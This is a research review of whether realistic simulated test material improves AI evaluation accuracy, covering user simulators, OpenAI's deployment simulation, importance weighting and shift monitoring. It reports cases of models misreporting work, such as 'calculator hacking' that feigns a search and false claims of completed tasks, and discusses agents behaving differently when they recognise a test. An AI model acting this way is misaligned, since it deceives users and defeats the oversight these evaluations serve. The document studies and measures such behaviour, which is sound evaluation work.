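The harness allows a cleaner comparison because it mainly changes the environment. Concerning behaviour rose slightly for most models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It rose most for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, although that model's win rate rose only from 1 to 3 percent. If that rise in concerning behaviour is not due to chance, the real prompts and tools changed what the model did but made the audits barely harder to recognise.

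## Studies that measured both separability and evaluation error

A few studies have measured both how easily simulated material can be distinguished from real material and how far test results based on it were from real results. They give mixed evidence that harder-to-detect material makes a test more accurate. Such material sometimes improves estimates of a system's performance, but rankings of systems are often correct without it.

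### Predicting lost accuracy from divergence

In *To Annotate or Not?*, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) studied a similar question for ordinary classifiers. They tried to predict how much accuracy a language-processing model would lose in a new domain, without any labels from that domain. They compared several predictors, including divergences such as the proxy A-distance and measures based on the model's own confidence. The best predictions were off by 2.15 percent for sentiment classification and 0.89 percent for labelling parts of speech. However, to learn how divergence relates to lost accuracy, the method needs labelled data from other domains. Testing agents this way would require several pools of tasks with known real outcomes, which few testers have.

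*Domain Divergences* (Kashyap et al., 2020) compared 12 measures across 130 combinations of domains. Classifier-based measures worked well with modern embeddings, but simple comparisons of word frequencies were still highly competitive. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory et al., 2021) found that several standard distances between image collections did not reliably predict lost accuracy. The drop in the model's average confidence predicted it much better, cutting the prediction error by almost half on some difficult natural shifts.

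Confidence probably has an advantage because it comes from the model under test, so it changes only if a shift affects that model, while a source classifier responds to any difference. However, an agent that takes dozens of actions has no equally simple confidence score.

### Simulated search users

*AutoSim*, which simulates people who ask a search system a series of related questions, comes closest to answering the question directly. It uses data from iKAT, an annual test run by the US standards institute NIST, whose assessors judge which passages are relevant. iKAT's organisers wrote the messages used to represent real users in the comparison.

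The researchers first tried to make a language model write more like these users by changing its prompt. They told it to be brief, gave it examples of real messages, and ran an automated loop that revised the instructions. None of this lowered the AUC of a real-versus-simulated classifier below about 0.85 (one table gives 0.84). They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on real messages, and the AUC fell to 0.45, which is no better than guessing. Four more rounds of training against a classifier left the AUC between 0.42 and 0.50, so ordinary fine-tuning had already removed all the differences the classifier could detect.

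A stronger classifier had an AUC of 0.51 on the fine-tuned simulator, compared with 0.94 on the original. The classifier was not generally weak, since it could tell real messages from copies with slightly altered politeness almost perfectly. But the test set came from only 82 turns, so the standard error is about 0.04 and the true AUC could be as high as 0.59.

Other results suggest that a difference remained. Three people who read whole dialogues recognised the original simulator in 28 to 30 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in only 4 to 11. *AutoSim* treats this as a failure to tell the fine-tuned simulator from real users, but someone guessing would get four or fewer right only about three times in 100,000. At least one annotator had apparently noticed a consistent difference and mistaken it for a sign of a real user, as the judge in *TRACER* did. The fine-tuned simulator also repeated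 itself more across messages, which a classifier that scores one message at a time can't detect. Only 54 percent of its two-word phrases were distinct, compared with 84 percent for real users.

To measure the effect on evaluation, the researchers ran each simulator's queries through a search engine and scored the top five passages using nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top. The table shows how far each simulator's average score was above or below the average for real users.

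| Source of the queries | Classifier AUC | Error, iKAT 2024 (116 turns) | Error, iKAT 2023 (41 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.88 to 0.94 | +0.136 | +0.009 |
| Prompt asking for brevity | above 0.9 | +0.087 | −0.028 |
| Default queries cut to a realistic length | not reported | +0.071 | −0.042 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 0.45 | +0.014 | +0.015 |

On the 2024 data, fine-tuning reduced the overestimate by about 90 percent, and the remaining error could be due to chance. A developer who required a score of at least 0.05 and tested with the default simulator would have approved a search system that scored about 0.15 with simulated queries but 0.02 with real ones. Real users' queries found nothing relevant on 86 percent of the turns. On those turns, the default simulator's queries found something relevant 57 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned simulator's queries did so 14 percent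 of the time.

The 2023 data don't show the same benefit. None of the errors there is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the fine-tuned simulator was no more accurate than the default one. The error also didn't always follow the AUC. Asking for brevity removed about a third of the 2024 error, even though the classifier could still easily recognise the messages.

Rankings were accurate without any of this realism. The researchers built 12 search systems for each year and ranked them by the simulator's satisfaction ratings for the passages they returned. They compared this ranking with NIST's using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.66 for 2023 and 0.91 for both 2024 and 2025, which means that about 55 and 63 of the 66 pairs of systems, respectively, were in the same order.

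This result is less surprising because a separate part of the simulator judges relevance, and the fine-tuning changed only how the simulated user writes. Removing the simulated user's personal background didn't hurt the ranking either. A user's messages help determine what an agent does, so unrealistic messages could affect a ranking of agents more than they affected the ranking here.

### Similar AUCs, different rankings

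*AutoSim* cites *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026), an earlier toolkit by one of the same authors, for the claim that a classifier's score is a poor indicator of whether a simulator ranks systems correctly. *SimEval-IR* compared four simulators of clicks on search results. For each simulator, Zerhoudi tested how well a classifier could distinguish simulated search sessions from real ones, then used the simulated clicks to rank ten artificial search systems and compared that ranking with one based on relevance judgments.

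| Simulator | AUC, TREC sessions | Tau, TREC | AUC, AOL sessions | Tau, AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers relevance and position | 0.577 | 0.778 | 0.910 | 0.822 |
| Also stops when satisfied | 0.768 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 1.000 |
| Considers position only | 0.747 | −0.067 | 0.919 | 0.067 |
| Imitates a language model's habits | 0.804 | 0.956 | 0.896 | 0.956 |

On the AOL data, classifiers detected two simulators with AUCs of about 0.91, but one simulator ranked the search systems well and the other did no better than chance. The simulator that ranked poorly clicks mostly on the top results regardless of their content, so its clicks can't be used to tell which system found better documents. On the TREC data, the simulator that was easiest to detect produced the best ranking.

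Zerhoudi repeated each combination of simulator and dataset six times, which gave 48 results. The correlation between the classifier's realism score and the accuracy of the ranking was only 0.09. On AOL alone it was 0.51, and the AUCs in the table suggest that the harder-to-detect simulators produced more accurate rankings there. Over both datasets, a simple comparison of how far down the page users clicked predicted ranking accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.43 in the expected direction.

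The two AOL simulators clearly show that an AUC does not certify validity. The correlation of 0.09 is much weaker evidence, because it comes from only eight cases (four simulators on two datasets), however often they are repeated. With eight independent cases, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.75. Three of the simulators also always ranked well, so the correlations mainly show whether a measure singled out the fourth.

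One of the toolkit's controls would also be useful for agent transcripts. Zerhoudi trains an extra classifier that sees only which data fields are present, and discards the main classifier's AUC if the extra one's reaches 0.55. The control catches cases where the main classifier may have learned to recognise a file format.

### People and simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of customers on τ-bench. In this benchmark, a tool-using agent helps airline and retail customers, who are normally played by a language model. The agent (GPT-5.2), the 165 tasks and the automatic scoring were the same for the people and the simulators.

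The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators. Most general-purpose models used as simulators inflated its success rate. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users lowered it, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' poor ability to follow the task instructions.

The study didn't train a source classifier, but its counts of simple features imply that one could easily have told simulated messages from real ones. About 49 percent of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15 percent of people's, so the total variation distance (TV) between single messages was at least about 0.34. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of people's. Simulators also tended to volunteer details that a person would give only when asked. Zhou and colleagues argue that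 this made the task easier for the agent. That is plausible, but they didn't vary these habits one at a time.

In a rough check of the published results, simulators that behaved more like people tended to give slightly more accurate success rates, but the correlation is small enough to be due to chance. Each of the 31 simulators has four scores for similarity to people's behaviour, such as communication style and reactions to errors. Each also has a calibration error, which is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, after grouping tasks by difficulty. The correlation between the average similarity score and the calibration error is about −0.15.

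Simulators that were more similar to people did not always have lower error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error, 0.081, as low as the error when one group of people was compared with others, but its average similarity to people was the third worst. GPT-5.1 had the second-best similarity and an error of 0.172. These similarity scores compare averages of hand-picked features, so a trained classifier might have ranked the simulators differently.

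Based on their findings, Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix one simulator, GPT-5-mini, by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back when the agent made mistakes. On a sample of 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from people's 6 percent. The calibration error also grew, from 0.18 to 0.29, so a developer who checked only politeness would have wrongly concluded that the simulator had improved.

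The human results are also an imperfect reference. The participants were paid crowd workers following a script, not customers with real problems. They judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic score counted as failures. A perfectly realistic simulated customer would reproduce the 63.6 percent, but that number is a poor measure of whether customers got what they wanted, and a source classifier can't detect mistakes in the scoring.

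### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's method of replaying the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with a new model produces some of the least detectable test material so far. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read whole transcripts and decide whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations and 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional evaluations.

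The differences between these percentages give lower bounds on TV:

| Compared with real conversations | Labelled "evaluation" (percent) | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9 to 100 | 0.935 to 0.946 |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1 | 0.003 |

The detector looked only for signs of a test, so the 0.003 doesn't mean that simulated and real conversations are nearly identical. The comparison was also an easy one, because the openings were real and GPT-5.2 had written the responses in both pools. Before a real launch, the openings would come from conversations with an older model.

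Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three releases. The forecasts were fairly accurate overall, with a typical error that OpenAI puts at a factor of 1.5. They also compared the simulation with "Challenging Prompts", a standard OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. Among comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13.

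Both tests use real prompts, so a judge who looked at one prompt at a time might find nothing artificial in either. The main difference is that the simulation uses a random sample of conversations, while the other test uses ones deliberately chosen to be difficult. A test with realistic items can therefore still give an inaccurate forecast if their proportions are wrong.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. It was closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. Many rates had hardly changed, and for those, the simulation's errors were larger than the actual changes.

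### The 21-fold error

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns, about 21 times the forecast. The detector test used GPT-5.2, so its results can't be compared directly with this error.

Testing GPT-5.4 in the same way would probably not have revealed the problem. The two rates differ by only 33.5 per 100,000, so TV is only guaranteed to be at least 0.0003. If the pools differed in no other way, a classifier that recognised every case of calculator hacking would need about 55 million held-out items to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, according to the power formula for classifier two-sample tests. Counting the cases in 100,000 responses from each pool would make the difference obvious, with about 2 in one pool and 35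 in the other.

This problem is general because most serious misbehaviour is rare. Even a true TV of 0.003 would allow a rate to be wrong by 300 cases per 100,000 turns, which is more than the actual GPT-5.4 rate for 19 of the 20 behaviours. A near-chance AUC therefore gives almost no reassurance about how often a rare failure will happen.

Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own real conversations and on openings from GPT-5.2 conversations, to separate errors caused by the environment from errors caused by changed conversations. A difference between the first run and the real rates had to come from the environment, and a difference between the two runs had to come from the conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect these environment errors came mainly from software that generated responses differently from the real product,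 and they have since fixed it.

The two kinds of error can also partly cancel out. A forecast may then be accurate only by luck, and fixing one source of error could make the forecast worse.

The mix of conversations also matters, because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent conversations, although product changes during the same period make this evidence less certain.

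### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, and an unreleased model can't safely run on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model generate the tool results. They started from about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. A GPT-5.4 judge saw the shared opening of a session with one real and one simulated continuation, and had to pick the real one.

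With a basic tool simulator, the judge picked the simulated continuation in 11.6 percent of pairs. The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result when the agent made the same tool call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to online services

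With all four, the win rate rose to 49.5 percent. If the judge scored each continuation independently, AUC fell from 0.88 to about 0.5 and the lower bound on total variation distance fell from 0.52 to 0.005.

Misbehaviour rates were also close to real ones, "just about, within error bars" according to OpenAI, when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools. This doesn't show that the rise in the win rate made the misbehaviour rates more accurate. To show that, the researchers would also have needed the rates from the basic simulator.

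The parity result also came from comparing real continuations produced by GPT-5.4 with simulated ones produced by GPT-5.5. Badertdinov and Golubev's results suggest that different agents leave recognisable patterns in their actions, so a trained classifier might well have told the two sets apart even if the simulated tools were perfect. The judge could not, which suggests that it missed information that was there.

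### Old public conversations

Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They didn't measure how easily a classifier could separate the two datasets, but it would probably be easy, since WildChat users were talking to much older models and had no access to today's tools. If so, the forecasts remained useful despite high separability.

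The errors differed greatly between kinds of misbehaviour, which the average doesn't show. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, so there was little opportunity for long tasks to go wrong. A single AUC for a classifier separating WildChat from current traffic couldn't have shown that WildChat was adequate for predicting harassment but poor for predicting false claims of completed work.

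WildChat did better at ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge the responses of 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, which generates audits. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of these models, even though WildChat consists of old, real chats and Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios.

As in *AutoSim*, ranking models seems to require much less realism than estimating the rate. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may partly measure common weaknesses, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare and dangerous behaviour it is meant to bring out. If so, both tests could agree on the ranking and still miss the model most likely to do something drastic.

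### Tuning a simulator against a discriminator

A discriminator is a source classifier or judge that developers use to improve a simulator. OpenAI's 49.5 percent win rate comes from this kind of process, in which Williams and colleagues alternately revised the prompts of the tool simulator and the judge over eight rounds. A win rate near parity could mean that the simulator had become very realistic, or that the judge had not improved enough to detect the remaining differences.

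A simulator can lower a discriminator's score by avoiding whatever that discriminator detects, even if it becomes less realistic in every other way. If the discriminator used for tuning can no longer distinguish simulated data from real data, this shows only that the difference it detected is gone.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) trained a user simulator with a reward for fooling a fixed discriminator. Within 75 training steps, the simulator had learned to get the maximum reward by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, which is unlike how people chat.

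To address this, they retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its new training data came from the latest version of the simulator and half from earlier versions, presumably to keep the simulator from going back to outputs that had fooled earlier discriminators. Zhu and colleagues' *DIAL* similarly trained a new classifier for every version of its simulator.

For the final test, Gul and colleagues used three classifiers on each simulator's conversations: a new discriminator trained for that simulator, another trained on the output of all the simulators, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. A conversation passed if at least one of the three classified it as real, which is a generous standard. About 72 percent of their simulator's conversations passed, compared with 10 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol with an ordinary prompt. The discriminators received only the user's messages.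 When Gul and colleagues included the assistant's replies, real and simulated conversations were perfectly separable, because different assistants had written the replies.

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations between people and a shopping assistant, then built one simulator with a prompt and another by fine-tuning on the human conversations. A discriminator trained on the prompted simulator recognised only 4 percent of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as simulated, while one trained on the fine-tuned simulator recognised all of them. A developer who didn't train a new discriminator would have wrongly concluded that the fine-tuned simulator was almost perfect.

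Their results also show how weak an untrained judge can be. A small Gemini model was right 57 percent of the time with only a prompt and 99 percent after training. A classifier that used only counts of single words and word pairs reached 92 percent. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model and OpenAI tuned its prompt, so the gap between prompting and training may be smaller for it. Still, a classifier trained on a few thousand of the simulated Codex sessions would be a much stricter test than the prompted judge behind the 49.5 percent figure.

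The ideal fresh discriminator would train on output from the final simulator, use real data not used in the tuning, and preferably be a different type of model. The second classifier in *AutoSim* met some of these conditions. If such a discriminator finds a clear difference, the earlier parity came from the tuning. If it finds none, the developer has better evidence of realism but still only a lower bound on TV.

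However, a fresh discriminator can't replace a check against real outcomes. Meshi and colleagues found that their discriminator recognised almost every simulated conversation, whichever simulator had produced it, so by that measure all the simulators were equally bad. But they also tested whether simulators based only on conversations with a good shopping assistant would react as people did to a deliberately unhelpful one. The fine-tuned simulator expressed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much like real shoppers, while the prompted one adapted less realistically.

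## Statistical methods that link a detected shift to lost performance

A source classifier's score and the change in an agent's failure rate can be completely unrelated, as two invented cases show.

In the first case, every generated task begins with the word "Task:" and no office task does, so a classifier separates the pools perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Half of the tasks in each pool involve someone outside the company. The agent leaks a file in 8 percent of those tasks and 2 percent of the others, and the first word doesn't affect these rates. Its overall leak rate is therefore 5 percent in both pools.

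In the second case, the two pools contain identical instructions, so the AUC is 0.5. But the email server has a hidden setting that either blocks messages to outside addresses or lets them through. It lets them through in 10 percent of the test tasks and 90 percent of the office tasks. The agent tries to send a confidential file outside in 20 percent of tasks, so it leaks the file in 2 percent of test tasks and 18 percent of office tasks.

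The "Task:" mark in the first case is harmless only because the agent ignores it. If the agent took the mark as a sign of a test and leaked less, the AUC would still be 1, but the test would understate the leak rate.

Lu and colleagues compared different weeks of real road tests of self-driving cars. The total variation distance (TV) between weeks was at least about 0.07, but the share of scenarios with an uncomfortable driving event barely changed, at 6.24 percent in one period and 6.08 percent in the other. To estimate how much a failure rate will change, a tester needs either outcomes from deployment or an assumption about how outcomes depend on inputs.

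### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses such an assumption to estimate the deployment failure rate from test results. Each test task gets a weight of s / (1 − s), the density ratio described earlier, where s is the classifier's score. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed tasks divided by the total weight of all tasks. Here is an invented test with five tasks:

| Task | Score | Weight | Did the agent fail? |
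|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | No |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | No |
| C | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| D | 0.50 | 1.00 | No |
| E | 0.75 | 3.00 | Yes |

The agent failed only on task E, one of five tasks, so the unweighted failure rate is 20 percent. Task E has 3 of the 5 units of weight, so the weighted rate is 60 percent. If the agent had failed only on task A instead, the weighted rate would be 5 percent.

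An estimate that depends so heavily on one task is imprecise, and the effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It equals the squared total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 25 / 10.375, or 2.4. The weighted estimate is roughly as precise as an ordinary average over 2.4 tasks.

The effective sample size falls sharply when the pools barely overlap. If the scores were 0.01 for tasks A to D and 0.90 for task E, the weights would be about 0.01 and 9, and the effective sample size would be 1.01. If the agent failed only on task E, the estimated failure rate would be 99.6 percent. If it succeeded on task E, the estimate would be below 0.5 percent, whatever happened on the other four. A larger test has the same problem if only a few of its tasks resemble deployment.

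Weighting cannot make up for deployment tasks that have no counterpart in the test. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that the guarantees for models trained with importance weights typically become vacuous in this situation.

Weighting can work well when there is enough overlap. In the earlier example, nine in ten test files but only one in ten office files had a "confidential" header, so the weights are 1/9 for files with the header and 9 for the others. The weighted leak rate is 0.9 × 1/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 9 × 30% = 27.2%, which is the true office rate. However, 1,000 weighted test files would have an effective sample size of only about 123.

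Lu and colleagues work out when this loss of precision is worth accepting. Weighting reduces the expected squared error if the squared bias it removes is larger than the variance it adds. In the header example, the bias is 22.4 percentage points, and by their large-sample formula, weighting reduces the error with more than about 33 test files. If the bias were only 2 points and the weights added the same variance, weighting would need about 4,200 files to reduce the error.

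Weighting fails in both cases that opened this section. In the first, no test task resembles an office task, so every weight is zero, even though the unweighted leak rate was right. In the second, every weight is 1, so the estimate stays at 2 percent when the true rate is 18 percent. Weighting assumes the agent fails equally often on the same input in both settings, and the hidden setting violates that assumption.

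### Weighting in road tests and safety classifiers

Lu and colleagues limit the damage from extreme weights by adjusting only the scenarios in regions where the two sources differ:

1. A classifier estimates which source each scenario came from, using a numerical summary of the scenario.
2. The method looks for groups of similar scenarios in which one source is clearly more common.
3. Each source scenario in such a group gets a weight equal to the group's share of the target data divided by its share of the source data, up to a cap. All other scenarios keep a weight of 1.

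On artificial data with a known difference, the true rate was 0.410, the unweighted estimate was 0.347, and the weighted estimate was 0.392.

The results on real roads are weaker evidence, although they look even better. Lu and colleagues weighted one day's scenarios to resemble each of the next two days, with about 90,000 scenarios per day. This cut the relative error in the estimated event rate from 4.2 to 0.6 percent for the second day and from 6.5 to 1.0 percent for the third. But the event rate was only about 1.1 percent, so chance alone could easily produce the original differences of 4.2 and 6.5 percent between days. The measured rates also likely differ from the true rates by more than the weighted estimates' errors of 0.6 and 1.0 percent, so part of the match is probably luck.

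The method makes no local adjustment when the classifier's accuracy is well above 60 percent, because the sources then differ almost everywhere. The classifier that Mehri and colleagues trained to separate real from simulated users was at least 91 percent accurate. The method would therefore not apply to many comparisons of generated and real agent tasks.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies four safety classifiers, which label prompts as harmful or harmless. Leong had each classifier return a set of labels that should include the right one 90 percent of the time. After the prompts changed, the right label was missing more often. Leong tried to correct this by weighting 300 old prompts by how closely they resembled the new ones.

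For three of the four classifiers, the weighting did almost nothing. A logistic regression on the classifiers' internal activations separated old from new prompts perfectly and gave the old ones weights near zero. Leong had restricted weights to between 0.1 and 10, so nearly all of them were set to 0.1. Equal weights give the highest possible effective sample size, here about 300 out of 300, which would normally be a good sign. A tester should therefore also check how many weights are at the limit.

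Compressing the activations to 32 numbers prevented the perfect separation for the two larger models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. On a collection of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, the share of Llama Guard's sets that included the right label rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent. Llama Guard's effective sample size fell from 300 to about 20. With 128 numbers, the weights for both models collapsed again.

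Leong didn't measure the size of the label sets, so it is unclear how useful this improvement is. A classifier that always returned both labels would include the right one every time. The experiment also changed more than the wording, because the old prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful.

Some of the apparent separation came from memorisation. Leong randomly split one set of prompts in two and trained the same kind of regression to tell the halves apart. For one safety classifier, the regression was 94 percent accurate on its training prompts but had a held-out AUC of only 0.53, and about 30 percent of the weights were still at the lower limit. Calculating weights from held-out scores should help, though it can't fix a lack of overlap between the pools.

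### Changed inputs and changed outcomes

A tester who knows the outcomes in both pools can investigate why the failure rates differ. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare outcomes on the kinds of input that both pools contain. They use a source classifier to find these inputs, because an item that the classifier can't confidently assign to either pool is probably common enough in both to compare.

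With pools of equal size, each test item's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment item's weight is the probability that it came from the test. Both sets of weights produce the same mix of inputs, with a density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities in the test and in deployment. No weight can exceed 1, so a single unusual item is less likely to dominate the result than in importance weighting.

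Suppose an email agent's tasks differ only in how they identify the recipient (all figures are invented percentages):

| How the task identifies the recipient | Share of test | Share of office | Share of shared region | Failure rate in test | Failure rate in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 75 | 25 | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| First name | 25 | 25 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| No name ("the usual people") | 0 | 50 | 0 | unknown | 30 |

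The classifier gives a full-name task a 25 percent chance of coming from the office and a first-name task a 50 percent chance. Weighting the test tasks by these probabilities gives 75 × 0.25 = 18.75 for full-name tasks and 25 × 0.50 = 12.5 for first-name tasks, a ratio of 60 to 40.

The overall failure rate is 4 percent in the test and 21 percent in the office. The method divides the gap of 17 percentage points into three parts:

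1. With the test's failure rates, changing from the test's mix of tasks to the shared mix raises the overall rate from 4.0 to 5.2 percent. This adds 1.2 points, because the harder first-name tasks become more common.
2. With the shared mix held fixed, changing from the test's failure rates to the office's raises the overall rate from 5.2 to 10.4 percent. These 5.2 points come from changed outcomes on the same inputs.
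3. With the office's failure rates, changing from the shared mix to the office's mix raises the overall rate from 10.4 to 21.0 percent. These 10.6 points come from tasks that the test rarely or never contains.

The developer should first add tasks without a named recipient, since they account for most of the gap. The second part suggests a difference outside the classifier's inputs, such as a larger address book in the office.

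This method needs outcome labels from both pools, so someone has to take a sample of real office runs and determine whether the agent failed in each one. With 300 labelled office runs, the standard error of the 5.2-point figure would be about 2.4 points, even with unlimited test runs and a perfect source classifier. That sample would be barely large enough to show that outcomes had changed at all.

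Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained on data from West Virginia was 70 percent accurate there and 61 percent accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the model, although it affects employment and differs between the states. The method attributed much of the lost accuracy to changed outcomes, and adding education raised the model's accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent.

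The hidden server setting is a similar case. The method would attribute the whole 16-point difference to changed outcomes. If the tester then recorded the setting and included it among the inputs, the method would attribute the 16 points to changed inputs instead, and the tester would know what to fix. With the "Task:" mark, the pools have no shared region until the tester removes the mark from the classifier's input. Cai and colleagues allow any choice of features, but the effects of omitted features may then appear as changed outcomes.

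Cai and colleagues also examined a model trained to recognise land use in satellite images, whose training also made it hard to tell from its internal features whether an image was old or new. This reduced the performance loss from changed features. But the same features now predicted land use less well in the new images, and the model did no better overall than one with ordinary training. Similarly, a developer who deletes whatever separates generated from real tasks could lower the AUC without narrowing the failure gap.

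### Tracking the failure rate

An alarm that responds to any shift may go off too often. Leong monitored a safety classifier's scores and raised an alarm when their distribution changed. When the harmless traffic came from more varied sources, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead propose monitoring the loss itself, such as whether each prediction was wrong. Their method uses a labelled sample from before deployment and a stream of labelled cases from deployment, whose labels can arrive late. The tester calculates an upper confidence limit for the original error rate and, after each new label, a lower confidence limit for the average error rate since deployment. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, such as 5 percentage points.

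The method guarantees that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is below a chosen level, however often the tester checks. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't guarantee this, because every extra check is another opportunity for a false alarm. The method assumes that the cases are independent and the loss has a known maximum, but it doesn't restrict how the data may shift.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, only some alterations to the images triggered the alarm. Moving the digits within the image was the most harmful change, though it may look like the least serious to a person.

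The alarm can be slow, especially if the error rate has risen only slightly. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that for a related method, the expected delay is inversely related to the size of the increase. Averaging over the whole deployment also delays the alarm. If an agent fails in 2 percent of its first 10,000 runs and 10 percent of the next 1,000, the average is only 2.7 percent.

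*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human labels needed by adding labels from another model. Suppose a language model flags failures in 6 percent of 10,000 transcripts. People then read another 400 and find failures in 4 percent, while the model flags 7 percent of the same 400. The model's rate is 3 percentage points too high on these transcripts, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 6 − 3 = 3 percent. This estimate is unbiased however bad the model's labels are, though better labels make it more precise. The method has the same kind of guarantee against false alarms as before.

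The extra labels gave a modest gain in their experiment with a question-answering model. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. With one true label and 15 model-made labels per step, the alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 without the model-made labels. Better labelling models gave earlier alarms.

### Tests based on disagreement

Two other methods need no labels from deployment. They were designed for classifiers, so the natural application in agent safety is to safety judges.

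*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a method that uses the original classifier, its labelled training data, and a small unlabelled sample from deployment. Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on the deployment sample. If it is easy to train classifiers that do both, the training data don't determine how to label the new items, so the original classifier may be getting them wrong.

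The statistic is the share of deployment items on which at least one new classifier disagrees with the original. Classifiers can disagree even without a shift, so Detectron repeats the training on samples of the same size from the original population. It raises an alarm if the deployment share is higher than in 95 percent of those trials, which sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent. A second version measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are.

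Ginsberg and colleagues compared Detectron with other methods on three shifts that had reduced accuracy. The table shows how often Detectron and an ordinary classifier two-sample test detected each shift, in percent:

| Data | New items | Two-sample test | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 10 | 3 | 37 | 35 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 4 | 83 | 92 |
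| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 10 | 11 | 97 | 97 |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 50 | 59 | 96 | 100 |
| Heart disease records | 10 | 15 | 24 | 45 |
| Heart disease records | 50 | 98 | 82 | 100 |

Detectron was much better at detecting shifts in the images, but all of these shifts were harmful, so the table doesn't show how often it would ignore a harmless one. Its formal guarantee covers false alarms when nothing has changed, so an alarm is good evidence of a shift but doesn't give a minimum for the lost accuracy. Detectron also assumes covariate shift.

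*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses a similar idea to calculate a maximum error rate from a classifier, labelled data from the original population, and unlabelled data from the new one. Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the original data and disagree with it on the new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the new data minus the rate on the original data.

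If the critic were always right, its disagreements with the first classifier would be that classifier's errors, and the discrepancy would equal the increase in its error rate. Nobody knows the right labels for the new data, so Rosenfeld and Garg look for a critic with as large a discrepancy as possible. They assume that it is at least as large as the discrepancy for the true labels. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

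new error ≤ original error + discrepancy + √((n + 4m) × ln(1/δ) / (2nm)),

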